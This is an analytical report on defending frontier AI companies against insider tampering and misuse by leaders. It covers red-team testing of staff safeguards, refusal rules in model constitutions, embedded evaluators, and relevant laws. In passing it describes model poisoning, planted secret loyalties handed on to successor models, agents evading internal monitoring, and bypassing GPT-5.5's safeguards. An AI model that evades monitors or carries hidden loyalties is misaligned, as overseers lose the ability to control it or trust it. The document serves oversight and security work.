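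The organiser of a red-team test should work outside the team being tested and write a sealed description of each attempt before it starts. Otherwise, a real insider who is caught could claim to have been part of an exercise. The organiser also needs the authority to stop a test before any change made in it reaches a model that people use.

For each attempt, the company records whether anyone caught it, how long that took, and who or what detected it. Suppose the tester adds the documents on Monday, training on the dataset begins on Tuesday, and an engineer reading the logs spots the problem on Thursday. The safeguards caught the attempt, but too late to protect the model. If the engineer found the documents by chance, the company should not count on that happening again. It should also record what happened next, since an alert achieves little if nobody suspends the tester's access.

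RAND already asks for part of this at SL3. An outside red team would receive an employee's credentials, the system's design and code, and any other access it requests that would help test another part of the system. RAND also suggests that the security team stage suspicious approaches to employees to see whether the employees report them. RAND's tests focus on theft, so a company worried about tampering would have to add attempts to change data, filters and monitors.

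Banerjee and Aarne propose that the American government organise red-team exercises. Teams from its intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, and private security firms would try to poison frontier models. Intelligence agencies know more about how real spies work than most commercial testers do. The agencies would also learn where the companies are weakest, so a company might want an agreement about how they use that knowledge.

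Even a skilled tester is an imperfect stand-in for an insider. A tester who has just received credentials lacks the trust that a long-serving employee has earned from the colleagues who approve changes. An employee who volunteers for the role has that trust but may damage it. A company also cannot ethically test how its staff respond to real threats against their families. The exercise therefore tests logs, approvals and monitors better than it tests people's resistance to pressure.

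Catching every attempt in a small test also doesn't show that the miss rate is low. Suppose the company catches all 20 of 20 attempts. If the true chance of missing an attempt were p, the chance of catching all 20 would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. So at 95% confidence, the company can rule out a miss rate above about 14%, but not one of 10%.

| Attempts, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
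|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

If the company missed one of the 20, the upper limit would rise to about 22%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real insider would do. Twenty versions of the same dataset change would reveal little about an attack on a monitor. Running 299 realistic attempts would be a serious burden, and staff who saw a staged attack every working day would start to treat real ones as tests. A company will probably learn more from running a few dozen varied attempts and studying how each failure happened than from trying to demonstrate a very low miss rate.

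There appears to be no published exercise in which a red team used an employee's access to test a frontier AI company's safeguards against misuse by staff, although companies may run such tests privately. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a project for "world-class internal red-teaming", which the company completed in October 2026. For that project, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but did not test what employees could do with their access.

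The closest published exercises to red-team tests of staff concern AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its models and found several new vulnerabilities. After a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) reported that the agents were much less likely to evade the monitoring because they did not know how it worked. Employees who maintain the monitoring do not have that disadvantage.

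## Checks on executives, owners and governments

Most safeguards that restrain staff depend on a superior who can say no. But when a chief executive wants unmonitored access to a model, the people who would have to refuse usually report to the chief executive.

### Why internal rules weaken at the top

Suppose a chief executive cites a confidential merger and asks for a copy of the strongest model on separate servers, without logs, for four people to use. Company rules require a second approver, so the chief executive asks the head of security, whom the chief executive hired. If somebody wants an independent review, the chief executive picks the reviewers. Nobody has broken a rule, and the merger may be real.

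Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the most consequential decisions at the leading companies, such as whether to deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents. They are chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety policies, and safety committees. This is reassuring if the concern is a scheming model, but less so if the concern is the leadership, because the people with the most to gain from an exception are often the ones who grant it.

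Leaders can also change the rules openly. They may have good reasons, but a policy can't bind people who are free to revise it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. In thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that a later version of the policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, and that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him with a list of costly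 choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model.

A board of directors has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. State officials have since tried to strengthen the board's duties. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The one the group considers most important requires that, in decisions about safety and security, directors consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Investors therefore can't legitimately demand that directors trade safety for profit. This restrains owners more than executives, because directors get much of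 their information about the company from its executives.

### Rules that tell a model to refuse

If AI replaces the staff whose refusal used to restrain a leader, the AI could refuse instead. Anthropic adopts this idea in its constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should never help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, and should refuse to help with lesser illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. When Claude helps to develop other models, it should shape them only in ways that its instructions and the intentions behind those instructions allow, and keep the work understandable to people.

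These rules would clearly forbid Claude from planting a secret loyalty for a rogue engineer. They are harder to apply to an order that comes through the company's official process, because Claude would have to recognise the order as an illegitimate bid for power, and a leader can show Claude only a harmless-looking part of the plan.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In its 2025 text, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic life. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, and no user, outside developer or OpenAI system message can override the top-ranked rules.

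The companies write these documents, revise them and decide how to train models on them. A leader who wants an obedient model can order a training run based on a different text, without having to persuade Claude. Outsiders would notice if a company deleted a sentence from the published version, but not if it left the sentence there and trained an internal model without it.

Unreleased models may not follow the rules at all. Anthropic's January text covers its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Helpful-only models are designed not to refuse requests. A plotting executive would presumably choose one of these, so the rules offer the least protection in the cases that matter most. They still have some value, because the executive must then deceive a model that follows them, retrain it or obtain an unrestricted one. Retraining and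 special access normally involve other people and leave records that an honest colleague or outside evaluator could find.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside testers have usually had a few days with a nearly finished model. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, records that the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days with versions of GPT-5.5. Such testing reveals nothing about what executives do with models that stay inside the company. Company reports don't make up for this. In an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei conceded of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

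In the same essay, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed as a remedy that Anthropic give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems (quoted in The Tribune, *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). They could then check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access" (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026). Later that month, executives from six companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

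Negotiating the terms was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

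| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Can examine** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models, training data, training records and monitoring systems | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their alignment |
| **Cannot examine** | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons | Material OpenAI has not approved in advance |
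| **Publication** | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | No results about models used only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic and covers a single large reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

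Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's projects but points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

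The restrictions on conversation matter most for catching an insider. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so an engineer who suspected an executive of tampering could hardly tell Apollo in secret. If an approved employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

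None of the announced projects looks specifically for a planted loyalty or for misuse by leaders, though some could find either by accident. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to find out whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors, which would include a model passing on a secret loyalty to its successor. METR's team at Anthropic might notice an unexplained exemption from monitoring, if the records it can see include one.

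Evaluators can't halt a training run or dismiss anyone, so their power lies in publishing what they find. They do sometimes publish criticism of the companies they evaluate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

At least one evaluator also has other business with the company it examines. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they examine. Nonprofits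 can raise funds instead, as METR did when it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and evaluators become insiders once they have a badge and a laptop. The evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, one precaution under discussion was to have company employees watch evaluators at work. That would protect trade secrets, but few people would accuse the chief executive of wrongdoing while a company employee was watching.

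### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Because this security requirement covers only unauthorised changes, it does not cover a change that the chief executive orders through the proper channels, even if its purpose is secret.

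The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes much of what an ambitious leader might do. It covers certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would probably not cover a model that quietly favours its owner in thousands of small decisions. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation may encourage routine compliance, but it is too small to deter someone who hopes to control a government.

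SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowers. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and regularly share the reports with officers and directors. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a storage engineer who discovers that a model has been swapped might have to rely on other laws. It covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to outside evaluators.

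A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission could matter. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. The public evidence does not settle who is right, and a company does need to punish real leaks. Either way, evaluators will learn less if employees think talking to them is dangerous.

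The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories must count insiders among the attackers their security is meant to resist, check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased model weights, and not retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities. They must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission, according to the code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This protects against insiders using the test questions to prepare a model for the next audit.

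Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers above the same revenue threshold to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The requirement begins only in January 2028, by which time some companies expect to have automated their research. Because developers will commission the audits themselves, their value as a check will depend largely on how strictly the state defines independence.

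Until such duties apply, officials often have to ask companies for information. Representative Greg Casar requested logs of OpenAI's security incidents in August 2026. OpenAI replied three weeks later without releasing them, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures. A letter can't compel an answer, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and its executives to testify under oath. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts can obtain more information than any evaluator, though usually long after the event.

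The companies also help shape these laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI supports mandatory national rules, and state laws until Congress acts. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. In a later essay, Amodei opposed broad federal override of state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

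### Governments as testers and customers

Governments can also act without passing laws. Besides the red-team exercises described earlier, Banerjee and Aarne want the United States to write voluntary security standards for AI developers, create a centre where companies and national security agencies can warn each other about threats, and fund research on detecting corrupted models. They argue that market incentives alone won't get this work funded, because customers notice immediately when a service goes down but may never notice that somebody has tampered with it.

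Government testers still depend on what companies let them examine. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute took no more than six hours to find a general way past the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Testers can't rule out a late change, accidental or deliberate, unless they can examine the version that people will use.

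A government has more leverage as a customer, because it can make access to the final version a condition of the contract. Buying from several developers, as described earlier, also protects it against a corrupt executive at one company. But this doesn't protect anyone against a corrupt government, which can use the competition between developers to find a willing supplier. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of refusing to build a model that puts a president's orders above the law. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the president has a 49% chance of finding a willing supplier. With only one developer, that chance would be 20%.

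The laws above do little about this danger. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have ordinary reasons for these exemptions, such as keeping details of their weapons secret, but the exempt systems are also the ones a head of state would need in a coup.

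The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over who should decide how the military uses a model. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise the systems they provide. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

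Each side had reason to see the other as an insider. To the Pentagon, a developer that can retrain a model or change its instructions has trusted access to a military system and could use it to obstruct an operation. To Anthropic, the Pentagon is a customer with legitimate access to a powerful model and no duty to respect the developer's limits. The ruling concerned a risk and did not establish that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

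The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, even if its motives were not. A developer's power to refuse might prevent an illegal order from being carried out, but a dishonest executive could use the same power to disable an ally's defences. However, excluding a supplier for insisting on limits leaves the government with fewer models to compare and shows the remaining suppliers that they could be excluded too if they refuse.

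A partial solution would be to treat both the developer and the military as potential insiders. They could agree on a model and its system prompt, sign a fingerprint of each, and require both signatures before anyone installed a different version. This would prevent Anthropic from altering the model during an operation and the Pentagon from removing its refusals. The two would still have to agree beforehand on what the model should refuse. If they agreed on something illegal, both signatures would be valid, and only a court or a legislature with the right to inspect the classified version could stop them.
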